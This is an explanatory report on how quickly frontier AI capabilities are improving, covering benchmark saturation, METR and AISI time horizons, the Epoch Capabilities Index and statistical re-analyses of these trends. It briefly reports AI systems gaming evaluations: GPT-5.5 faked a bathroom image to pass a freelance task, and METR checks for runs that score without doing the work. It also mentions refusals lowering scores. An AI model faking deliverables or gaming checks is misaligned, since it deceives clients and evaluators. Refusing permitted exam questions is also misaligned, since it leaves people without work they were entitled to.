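# How fast frontier AI is improving, how governments and companies have reacted, and whether the trend can be planned on

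## Background: benchmarks, frontier models and rates of progress

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is now far behind. In early November 2026, the frontier models included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. All of these are large language models, programs that learn from enormous quantities of text how to produce more of it. Companies increasingly run them as agents, which operate software and work through tasks of many steps on their own. Developers restrict access to some frontier models. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Google first gave Carbon only to selected cybersecurity defenders, and that Anthropic keeps Mythos 5.2, which is Fable 5.2 with different safeguards, for vetted users in cybersecurity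 and the life sciences.

Since 2024, frontier models have improved faster than most forecasters expected, and in 2026 finance ministers, regulators, legislators and company directors gave the subject new attention. Did the speed of improvement cause that attention, and is the improvement steady enough to plan on? Both answers depend on what counts as improvement and how to measure it.

### How a score comes about

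Researchers mostly measure AI progress with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The simplest kind is a multiple-choice exam, where the score is the percentage of questions the model gets right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that random guessing on four options earns 25%, so the useful part of the scale starts there. FrontierCode 2.0, a programming benchmark, instead counts a model's change to a real open-source project as a success if it is good enough to merge. Tasks such as drawing a floor plan or designing an advertisement have no answer key, so somebody has to look at the work.

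The evaluator also decides how long the model may think about each task (its "effort" setting), which tools it gets, and what software to wrap around it, and these choices affect the score. In the launch comparison that Franzen describes, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode and Carbon scored 41.1%, but Fable ran at a very high effort setting and Carbon at medium. More effort does not always raise the score. Fable scored lower at its maximum setting than one step below it, and the maximum setting cost $44.70 per task, compared with $6.72 at "high".

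Refusals also affect scores. Fable 5, an earlier version, declined to answer 9% of the questions on one exam when the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ran it, and still got the highest score recorded up to then. On other tests, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, its ranking dropped significantly where the evaluators scored refusals as failures. A gap of a few points between two models therefore means little unless the same people tested both in the same way. A rise from single digits to three quarters is still meaningful when the testing differs, because it is so much larger.

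### What saturation does to a trend line

Benchmarks eventually saturate, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and the benchmark no longer separates them. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND.

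Saturation distorts the line well before the ceiling. Ho and colleagues model a score as

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the capability of the model, D the difficulty of the benchmark, and α a slope that depends on how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Set α to 1 and suppose that capability grows by exactly one unit a year, starting four units below the benchmark's difficulty. The yearly scores are then 2%, 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. Someone watching that benchmark would report stagnation, then a breakthrough, then a slowdown, and would be wrong each time, because the underlying growth never changed.

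Benchmark scores are as uninformative near zero as they are near the maximum. GPT-2 was a much better model than the original GPT, but both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Capability indices therefore combine many benchmarks of different difficulty into a single score.

Benchmark designers want room for improvement, so they pick tasks that current models fail. A first score near zero is therefore partly a result of that choice, and so is some of the steep rise that follows. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) note in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks often compare new AI with older AI, when the comparison with people may be more interesting.

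### Three before-and-after pairs

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, published by Hendrycks and colleagues in 2020, introduced MMLU, a four-option exam in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. GPT-3, the best model they tested, scored about 44%, 19 points better than guessing. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in March 2023, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached 86.8% in March 2024. Those scores left only 13 or 14 points for measuring later progress, yet on Ho and colleagues' capability scale, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is about six times what frontier models gain in four months.

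Phan and colleagues released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025, intended as a harder benchmark. It has 2,500 questions from subject specialists and excludes questions that the leading models of the day could already answer. The best score on the full set was 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

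The two figures are not quite comparable, because the models of early 2025 answered without tools. In a table of scores from June 2026 in R&D World (2026), Mythos 5 got 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with them, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 41.4% and 52.2%. Tools might therefore explain five to eleven points of the 66-point rise. The same table gives a small reason for caution about extrapolating in a straight line. With tools, Mythos 5 did no better than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, which had scored 64.7%, but by November the record was almost ten points higher.

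*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on freelance projects, which are closer to a job than exam questions are. It contains 240 projects, including product designs, animations, architectural drawings and data analyses. Each comes with the client's brief, the input files and the work that a professional delivered. The median completion time for the professionals was 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. An AI agent gets the brief and the files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which they judge that a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%.

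Later gains were uneven. By the middle of 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the record had risen to 4.17% and then, with Fable 5, to 15.8%. In November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Its table puts GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5.5 at about 21%, so the latest jump came from one model, not the whole field. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought the 41.3% result alone established that the model could do things that were previously impossible.

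Part of the rise comes from better test conditions. For the mid-2026 round, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent to criticise its drafts. The budget was $50 a project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. This is a defensible way to find out what a model can do, but it means the trend line reflects changes in both the models and the test setup.

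Human judging is slow and expensive, but the Center has good reason to keep it, because the automated judge it built overrated GPT-5.5. The Center tuned that judge on older models, whose combined rate under human judging was 3.3%. The automated judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while human judges scored it at 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and judges could detect this only by opening the 3D model.

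A score of 41.3% also doesn't mean that Fable 5.2 can do 41% of a remote worker's job. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested frontier models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong and colleagues found that the leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the scoring rubric, but work with that score can still be unusable. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a later round in which none of six models met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

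### Doubling times

People who follow AI tend to give its rate of progress as a doubling time, the time a measured quantity takes to double. This works badly for percentage scores because they can't exceed 100%. The record on the Remote Labor Index rose 16.5-fold in a little over a year, doubling about every three months. One more doubling would take it to 83%, and it could not double again after that.

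A doubling time makes sense for a quantity without a ceiling. The most popular is the time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. If the doubling time is d months, the quantity grows in a year by a factor of

2^(12/d)

because a year contains 12/d doublings. These are the values for three doubling times.

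| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | about 3.3-fold | about 11-fold |
| 4.3 months | about 7-fold | about 48-fold |
| 3.6 months | about 10-fold | about 100-fold |

Doubling times of 4.3 and 3.6 months differ by only three weeks, but over two years the shorter one gives a projection about twice as high. Anyone planning a power station or a regulator's budget on such a figure needs to know how precise the estimate is.

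Estimates of how quickly AI time horizons double are often imprecise. Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier capability rises by 0.55 units a year on their scale, which they convert into a 7.6-fold yearly growth in time horizon. That growth implies a doubling time of 12 × ln 2 / ln 7.6, or about 4.1 months. They give the doubling time as "4 months" in a footnote but "around 5 months" in the main text, which would mean growth of only 5.3-fold a year. Even if the conversion is exact, their confidence interval for the yearly gain, 0.45 to 0.67 units, corresponds to doubling times from about 3.4 to 5 months.

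Most time-horizon figures come from METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses the method of Ho and colleagues. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also test frontier models.

### The two claims

One claim is that the speed of capability gains caused the urgency of 2026. The other is that the trends are regular enough to plan around. Either could be true without the other. A single jump could alarm a finance ministry because nobody had predicted it, and capabilities could improve steadily for years without a minister noticing.

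Regularity is the easier one to test. A backtest extends the line using only the data available at some past date, then compares the forecast with what followed. If the method keeps working on dates and models its designers had not seen, planners can use it. A line that fits the past well is much weaker evidence, because many curves will fit a few years of data.

The causal claim is harder to establish, because so much rose at the same time. It also requires distinguishing the speed of progress from the level of ability. An official who worries that a model can break into banks is reacting to its ability, and might worry just as much if it had taken twenty years to build. If officials were reacting to speed, they would cite rates of improvement, say that an ability had arrived earlier than they planned for, shorten review periods or bring deadlines forward. The evidence would be strongest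 if such decisions came soon after a new measurement and before any accident or press campaign, and if officials who had seen the measurements acted sooner than similar officials who had not.

We should expect different evidence for each rival explanation. If publicity drove attention to AI, that attention should follow launches and headlines whether or not the models had improved much. ChatGPT, for example, set off a wave of public interest in late 2022, although its model was only a modest advance on what OpenAI already offered developers. If incidents drove attention, speeches and bills should come within days or weeks of a particular event, name it, and propose remedies for that kind of failure. If lobbying drove it, there should be records of meetings, and legislators should have used wording from a company's or campaign group's submission.

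If commercial adoption were driving concern about AI, directors and ministers would talk about customers, costs and jobs, and the heaviest users of AI would worry first. Hong and colleagues observe that AI's economic impact seems to grow more slowly than the list of benchmarks on which it beats people, so a sudden rise in political attention would match the growth in benchmark results more closely than the growth in sales.

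One of these causes can also lead to another. A rapid gain in ability may make an incident possible, and the incident may then get a minister's attention. The speed of progress would help explain the government's response in that case, even if no official ever mentioned a benchmark, but only if slower progress would have left time to prevent the incident. Showing that requires evidence about the defences, such as a safeguard that was already being prepared but came too late.

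## How the speed of progress is measured

Showing that officials reacted to the speed of AI progress requires a measure of that speed, and three organizations produce one. METR estimates the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete, AISI does the same for hacking tasks, and Epoch AI combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into an index.

### METR's time horizon

METR's measurement, introduced in March 2025, starts with how long tasks take people. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete each task as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts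 as a two-hour task, whereas an ordinary average would give two and a half. For some tasks without reliable human times, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time somebody took when checking that the task worked.

The version of the test that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 self-contained tasks that software can score. Each task must also be a single, connected piece of work. Debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes another fault, can be one long task, but solving a thousand one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times.

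Next, METR connects the AI model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and passes the results back, and adjusts this setup on a small set of practice tasks. The model then gets six attempts at every task in the main set. Reviewers look for runs in which it got the score without doing the work, and check that it didn't simply run out of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

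METR then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. Longer tasks are harder, so the curve slopes downwards. It is the same S-shaped function σ as in the benchmark model above, and one way to write it is

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

where t is the time the task takes a human, p is the model's chance of success, and β is how sharply success falls each time the task doubles in length. The remaining number, h, is the 50% time horizon: when t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half.

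A hypothetical agent that succeeds in 80% of its attempts at 30-minute tasks and 20% of its attempts at eight-hour tasks shows how time horizons are calculated. Its odds of success fall from 4 to 1 on the short tasks to 1 to 4 on the long ones, a factor of 16. Eight hours is four doublings of 30 minutes, so the odds halve with each doubling, to 2 to 1 at one hour and even at two hours. The agent's 50% time horizon is therefore two hours, and its 80% time horizon is 30 minutes. A real fit uses all the runs at once, and the points scatter around the curve. The formula assumes that every doubling of task length adds the same difficulty, but Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that this fails for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes.

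A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for capable people who are new to the project. Somebody who already knew the project would often need less time, so METR advises readers to think of a new hire or a freelance contractor.

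The last step turns the horizons into a rate of progress. METR takes the models that were the best available when they came out and fits a straight line to the logarithm of their horizons:

log₂ h = a + b × (release date)

The slope b is the number of doublings per unit of time, so the doubling time is 1/b.

You can roughly check this with two models from *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 revision of the measurement. The first GPT-4, from March 2023, has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, has one of 320 minutes. That is a 91-fold increase in 32 months, or about 6.5 doublings at 4.9 months each. METR's regression over all the leading models since 2023 gives 4.3 months. Its line is probably steeper in part because a November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of only 3.6 minutes, which lowers the early part of the line.

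Working with logarithms protects the doubling time from some errors. If METR's human times were all double their true values, every model's horizon h would be doubled too, but log₂ h would rise by exactly one for each model and the slope would not change. This is why *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), could find that doubling times moved by less than 10% while the horizons themselves were much less secure. If the human times were instead off by a factor that grew with task length, the slope and the doubling time would change.

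### From seven months to under four

METR originally estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026 it published a figure of 4.3 months for models since 2023, and a figure of 3.6 months appeared in November. The three figures use different starting years and different sets of tasks, and both choices greatly affect the result, so the shrinking numbers may not reflect a steady acceleration.

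For the January revision, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests to Inspect, a software framework from AISI, though this had little effect on the results. It then made new estimates for 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. These are METR's doubling times on the old and new tasks.

| Tasks | Models in the trend | Doubling time | Confidence interval |
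|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2019–2025 | 196 days (6.4 months) | 162–223 days |
| Original | since 2023 | 165 days (5.4 months) | 129–211 days |
| Revised | since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 107–161 days |
| Original | since 2024 | 109 days (3.6 months) | not given |
| Revised | since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) | not given |

The fall from 196 days to 131 has two causes of nearly equal size. Starting the trend line in 2023 accounts for 31 days and reflects a real difference between the earlier and later years. The new tasks account for the other 34 days, which come from measuring much the same models again. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6. Higher estimates for recent models and lower ones for old models made the line steeper. METR believes that the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread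 of difficulty. It considers the revised suite better overall, which seems fair given how few long tasks the original had, but the 34-day drop isn't evidence that AI is improving faster.

METR calculates the confidence intervals by drawing random samples of its task families, tasks and runs, then repeating the analysis on each sample to see how much the estimate varies. The interval therefore shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks happened to be in the suite. Even the tighter interval for the revised tasks leaves planners with a lot of uncertainty. A doubling time of 161 days means about 23-fold growth in two years, while one of 107 days means about 113-fold.

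The revised suite soon became too easy. Claude Opus 4.6 came two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model solves nearly every task, there are too few failures to show at what task length its success rate drops to one half. The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks, because METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

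METR responded with a larger update on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including some that call for judgment, where models still fell short of people. The summary also gives the original plot's doubling time as four months. That is close to the January 2026 figure, but the original plot, from March 2025, showed seven months.

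The figure of 3.6 months comes from the technology news site The Information. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays it along with the finding that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The two findings are roughly consistent. Going from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to a 40-hour week takes 2.9 doublings, and models did this within a year, so each doubling took about four months or a little less. At the original pace of one doubling every seven months, models would have reached a working week in mid-2027.

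Whether progress has sped up since January depends on which January estimate is used for comparison. The latest doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is shorter than the 131 days (4.3 months) estimated for models since 2023, but within that estimate's confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. It is longer than the 89 days estimated for models since 2024, which would mean progress has slowed. The interval is not a strict test, because it reflects how the estimate could vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and METR keeps many tasks from one version to the next. Still, the change from 4.3 to 3.6 months is weak evidence of acceleration, because re-measuring mostly the same models in January moved the estimate by more than a month.

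### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Measuring a time horizon requires hundreds of tasks and many hours of paid human work. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* avoids both by combining benchmark scores, most of which already exist. But benchmarks saturate, so GPT-4 and a model from 2026 may have hardly any useful tests in common.

The index gets around this by using overlaps in which tests the models took. If one model took an easy and a medium test, and a second took the medium test and a hard one, their results on the medium test connect all three tests. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, since those would be only loosely connected to the rest.

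Ho and colleagues use the equation from the background section, score = σ(α(C − D)), where each model has a capability C and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. An algorithm estimates these numbers by starting with every C and D at zero and every α at one, then adjusting them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The predicted scores depend on C and D only through their difference, so adding five to every capability and every difficulty would change nothing. They fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

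On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The equation predicts scores of 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5 on WinoGrande, a gap of 10 points. On a benchmark with the same slope but a difficulty of 2.65, it predicts 26% for GPT-4 and 50% for GPT-5, a gap of 24 points.

One number can't describe a model completely. Claude models do better on a well-known coding benchmark than their index values predict and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models show the reverse. This may not matter much for tracking the frontier, but a company can move the index by concentrating on the kinds of test it includes.

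The equation includes neither a model's release date nor the computing power used to train it, so nothing in the method forces capability to rise steadily. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the leading models rose by 0.55 units a year, which is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at 2.09, and GPT-5.

To translate the units into something familiar, they compared them with METR's horizons and found the relation

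time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

A formula for converting scores on Epoch's index into METR time horizons, fitted on about 60% of the models with both figures, held up well on the others (R² = 0.85). It gives GPT-4 a horizon of just under four minutes and GPT-5 one of about three hours, close to what METR measured. Each rise of 0.19 units on the index doubles the horizon, so a straight line on Epoch's index corresponds to a constant doubling time on METR's chart, and an acceleration would show up as a steeper line.

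*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread that a pseudonymous blogger began that year, cites an Epoch AI analysis in which the frontier's rate of improvement roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024 and was fairly constant before and after. The change came with the first reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before they answer. If that analysis is right, 0.55 units a year is an average of a slower period and a faster one, and someone extrapolating from it in December 2025 would have expected too little progress.

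nostalgebraist then separates the companies, and the picture changes again. The acceleration of 2024 was OpenAI's. It overtook the others and set nearly every record for a while, so the frontier's trend and OpenAI's trend became almost the same. Anthropic's models showed no speed-up at that point, but their slope roughly doubled in late 2025, which is visible in the public index without Anthropic's internal version of it. Each company had one speed-up, and the frontier is not moving four times as fast as before. The data for single companies are sparse and noisy, so the exact size of each change is uncertain. But it is a real problem for anyone who reads the frontier line as the pace of the whole field, since a new leader with a steeper slope will bend that line even if nobody else has changed speed.

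Epoch AI has since rescaled the index and now calculates it with a Bayesian model. Barry writes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. On the new scale, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that this is higher than the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. The 174 can't be compared with GPT-5's 2.65 or the yearly gain of 0.55, because the units are different.

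### AISI's cyber time horizon

The UK government's AISI has its own estimate of progress in hacking. It tests models on self-contained exercises in which they have to find and exploit a weakness, for instance by taking apart a program or breaking into a website. Like METR, it measures the length of each task by how long a human would need. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and uses estimates for the rest.

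AISI reports the horizon at 80% success and stops each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, and both choices lower its numbers. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a cyber horizon of 16 minutes under these conditions. The same model had a horizon of about two hours at 50% success on METR's original tasks. The stricter success rate alone could explain much of that gap, since it cut the horizon of the invented agent above to a quarter.

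The token limit keeps conditions equal for all models, and without it success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. But in other experiments, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens, AISI found that recent models gain the most from a larger budget. A fixed limit therefore holds back the newest models more than older ones and probably makes progress look slower than it is.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months, at both 50% and 80% success. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months. This raised the implied yearly growth from 2.8-fold to almost sixfold. AISI had few models to work with, so it tested whether any single one was responsible for the result. Leaving out one model at a time gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

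Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then landed well above both trends. The tests can't show how far above, because only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. AISI wrote that it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or part of a new, faster one. It also warned that its exponential curve is "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law".

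This was good advice, because within three months AISI's own estimate of the doubling time had almost halved, and the next two models did not fit the new estimate either. A government that had planned its cyber defences around a doubling time of eight months would have correctly expected progress but badly misjudged its speed.

AISI also runs cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attack takes many connected steps. A newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview completed one range, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. It did better than the version AISI had tested earlier. A trend line with one point per release does not show improvements between checkpoints of the same model.

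Later results from AISI concern levels of ability and gaps between models. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, open-weight models that anybody can download, matched the cyber performance of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025. If the frontier doubles every 4.7 months, the new gap is roughly 0.9 to 1.5 doublings. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the most difficult cyber range AISI had built in December 2026. This confirms how able the models are, but it doesn't help fit a trend because the first models to take the test passed it.

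### Do all three show acceleration?

The measurements overlap less than their similar doubling times suggest.

| Measurement | What it tracks | Slower rate | Faster rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Length of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, at 50% success | Doubling in about 7 months (2019–2025) | 4.3 months (since 2023), then 3.6 months (November 2026 estimate) |
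| Epoch Capabilities Index | Capability inferred from many benchmarks | Slope before mid-to-late 2024 | About twice that slope afterwards |
| AISI's cyber time horizon | Length of hacking tasks, at 80% success and 2.5 million tokens | Doubling in 8 months (November 2025 estimate) | 4.7 months (since late 2024), with two later models above the trend |

All three point to faster progress from about the end of 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The figures are even closer when calculated under similar conditions. AISI recalculated METR's trend at 80% success, starting with OpenAI's first reasoning model, and got a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included. AISI's own cyber figure for the same period was 4.7 months.

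Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because the same few models from the same few companies lead every chart. METR and AISI also both favour tasks with a definite right answer, where reasoning training works best. Epoch's index is a more useful check on METR's trend than AISI's horizon is, because it doesn't depend on estimates of how long tasks take humans. Large errors in METR's human times for long tasks would change the slope of its trend but not Epoch's. Both trends got steeper, so the speed-up of late 2024 is hard to dismiss as an error in METR's time estimates.

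A second acceleration, in 2026, is much less certain. METR's change from 4.3 to 3.6 months could come from its choice of tasks and starting year, and AISI's tasks were too easy to measure its two outliers precisely. In a research note of 5 December 2026, covered in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), three METR researchers found no break in early 2026 in either Epoch's index or METR's similar one. Fable 5.2's record came later in the year and was above trend, but one or two models are too few to establish a new slope.

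Another measure, log-perplexity, suggests that progress sped up sharply around February 2026. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token in a text, so lower is better. OpenAI published this figure for the base versions of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of code from its own codebase. Base models have learned to predict text but have not yet had the later training that turns them into assistants and agents. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written in response to the change, fits two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a factor of between four and ten, according to Techkoll.

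The researchers suggest that base models could start improving several times faster without changing the trend in the capability indices because a model's score depends on both how good its base model is and how well it uses additional output, such as a long chain of reasoning. The balance between the two has varied over time in OpenAI's models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made a related point on 4 December, writing that large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and gets rewards for success, had brought large gains on measures such as Epoch's index with almost no change in loss, the same kind of prediction error.

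That explanation would fit 2024 better than 2026, because in 2024 the index rose faster while OpenAI's log-perplexity hardly changed. If base models are now improving seven times as fast, the indices should have shown at least part of that speedup, unless OpenAI's gains from reasoning slowed at the same time or its own code is unusual test data. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, and the two companies measured loss on different data. The METR researchers call their explanation a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports.

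## Audits and re-analyses of the trend lines

Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, write that METR's chart of time horizons helped prompt calls to slow AI development, including from the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and US Senator Bernie Sanders. These calls came before the idea made front pages in the United States in the summer of 2026. METR publishes its data, so outsiders have refit it with other methods. They mostly agree that AI ability grew very fast up to 2026, but disagree about how precisely the rate can be known and whether it will last.

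### How much rests on one set of measurements

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) asked whether the public data are good enough to support a forecast that names a date. He assembled records on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026, 27 of them closed and 35 open-weight. Only seven had both an estimate of training compute (the computation used to train the system) and a METR 50% horizon. METR had measured 26 of the closed systems and none of the open ones. Compute estimates existed for every open system but were missing for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including all those from 2026.

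Outsiders can't reliably work out how much the horizon lengthens with extra compute. They can still plot horizons against release dates, but planners can't use that line to estimate what would happen if chip supply slowed or a government capped training runs.

Costa also compared model horizons on METR's original tasks with those on the revised set from January 2026, using seven models measured on both. If the new tasks had multiplied every horizon by the same factor, a line fitted to the logarithms of the new horizons against those of the old would have a slope of 1, and the growth rate would be unaffected. The slope was 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, if one model's horizon was eight times another's on the old tasks, it would be about 12 times the other's on the new tasks. Joining old measurements to new ones without adjusting for this will show an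 acceleration caused by the change of tasks.

The stretching seems to come from the oldest models. In METR's January figures, only two GPT-4s from 2023 and five models from 2025 have horizons on both versions. A line through all seven has a slope of about 1.26, but a line through the five from 2025 has a slope of about 1.03. Nguyen and Fithian's re-analysis suggests why the GPT-4 estimates moved so much. Among METR's tasks, those that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those that take two minutes, so a small change in a weak model's success rate can shift its horizon a long way. For the same reason, raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Comparisons among recent models are therefore probably safer than Costa's figure implies, though five models are too few to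 be sure.

With seven models, Costa's test had an 80% chance of detecting a distortion only if it was about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% distortion with the same reliability would take about 31 models measured on both versions. METR can't simply measure more of the older models, because companies have withdrawn some of them.

Costa's last finding is that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his records came from METR's programme, so a mistake in METR's tasks or human times could affect nearly three quarters of the evidence at once. He doesn't blame METR for this. He wants other organisations to run overlapping measurements for long enough to show whether any one programme is biased.

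Costa's paper is a single-author preprint, and he chose the systems himself, partly because they had the records he needed for a forecast linking compute to capability. His percentages describe that sample. A survey of all published scores would be much less concentrated, since Ho and colleagues used dozens of benchmarks for their index alone. In their data, the yearly gain rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units around April 2024. That is a factor of 1.95, just short of the doubling they had set as their criterion for an acceleration, but close to the 1.75-fold change implied by METR's move from a seven-month to a four-month doubling time.

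### Has progress begun to level off?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February that METR's data support a plateau about as well as they support exponential growth. They used METR's horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, and fitted an S-curve:

h = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here h is the horizon, d is the release date, γ is a ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the steepness and timing. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, where the curve has reached half its ceiling. METR had also fitted an S-curve and found an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues found one on 6 June 2025, which puts recent progress on the nearly straight middle part of the curve.

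Ge and colleagues' result depends heavily on how they count errors. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so a twofold error counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues instead minimised the squared error in minutes. Overestimating GPT-4's 5.4-minute horizon by a factor of two then adds a penalty of 29, while missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes by 10% adds about 300. The last few models therefore determine the fit, and they span little more than a year, over which many curves look straight.

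The best models of mid-2025 had horizons of roughly 100 minutes, so a simple S-curve with its inflection point then implies a ceiling of between three and four hours. METR had already estimated a longer horizon, 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models. Opus 4.6 followed in February with an estimate of about 12 hours, and even the lower bound of its confidence interval, at more than five hours, was above the S-curve's ceiling.

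Ge and colleagues had a second model, which took longer to test. It treats a model's horizon as the product of two technologies:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

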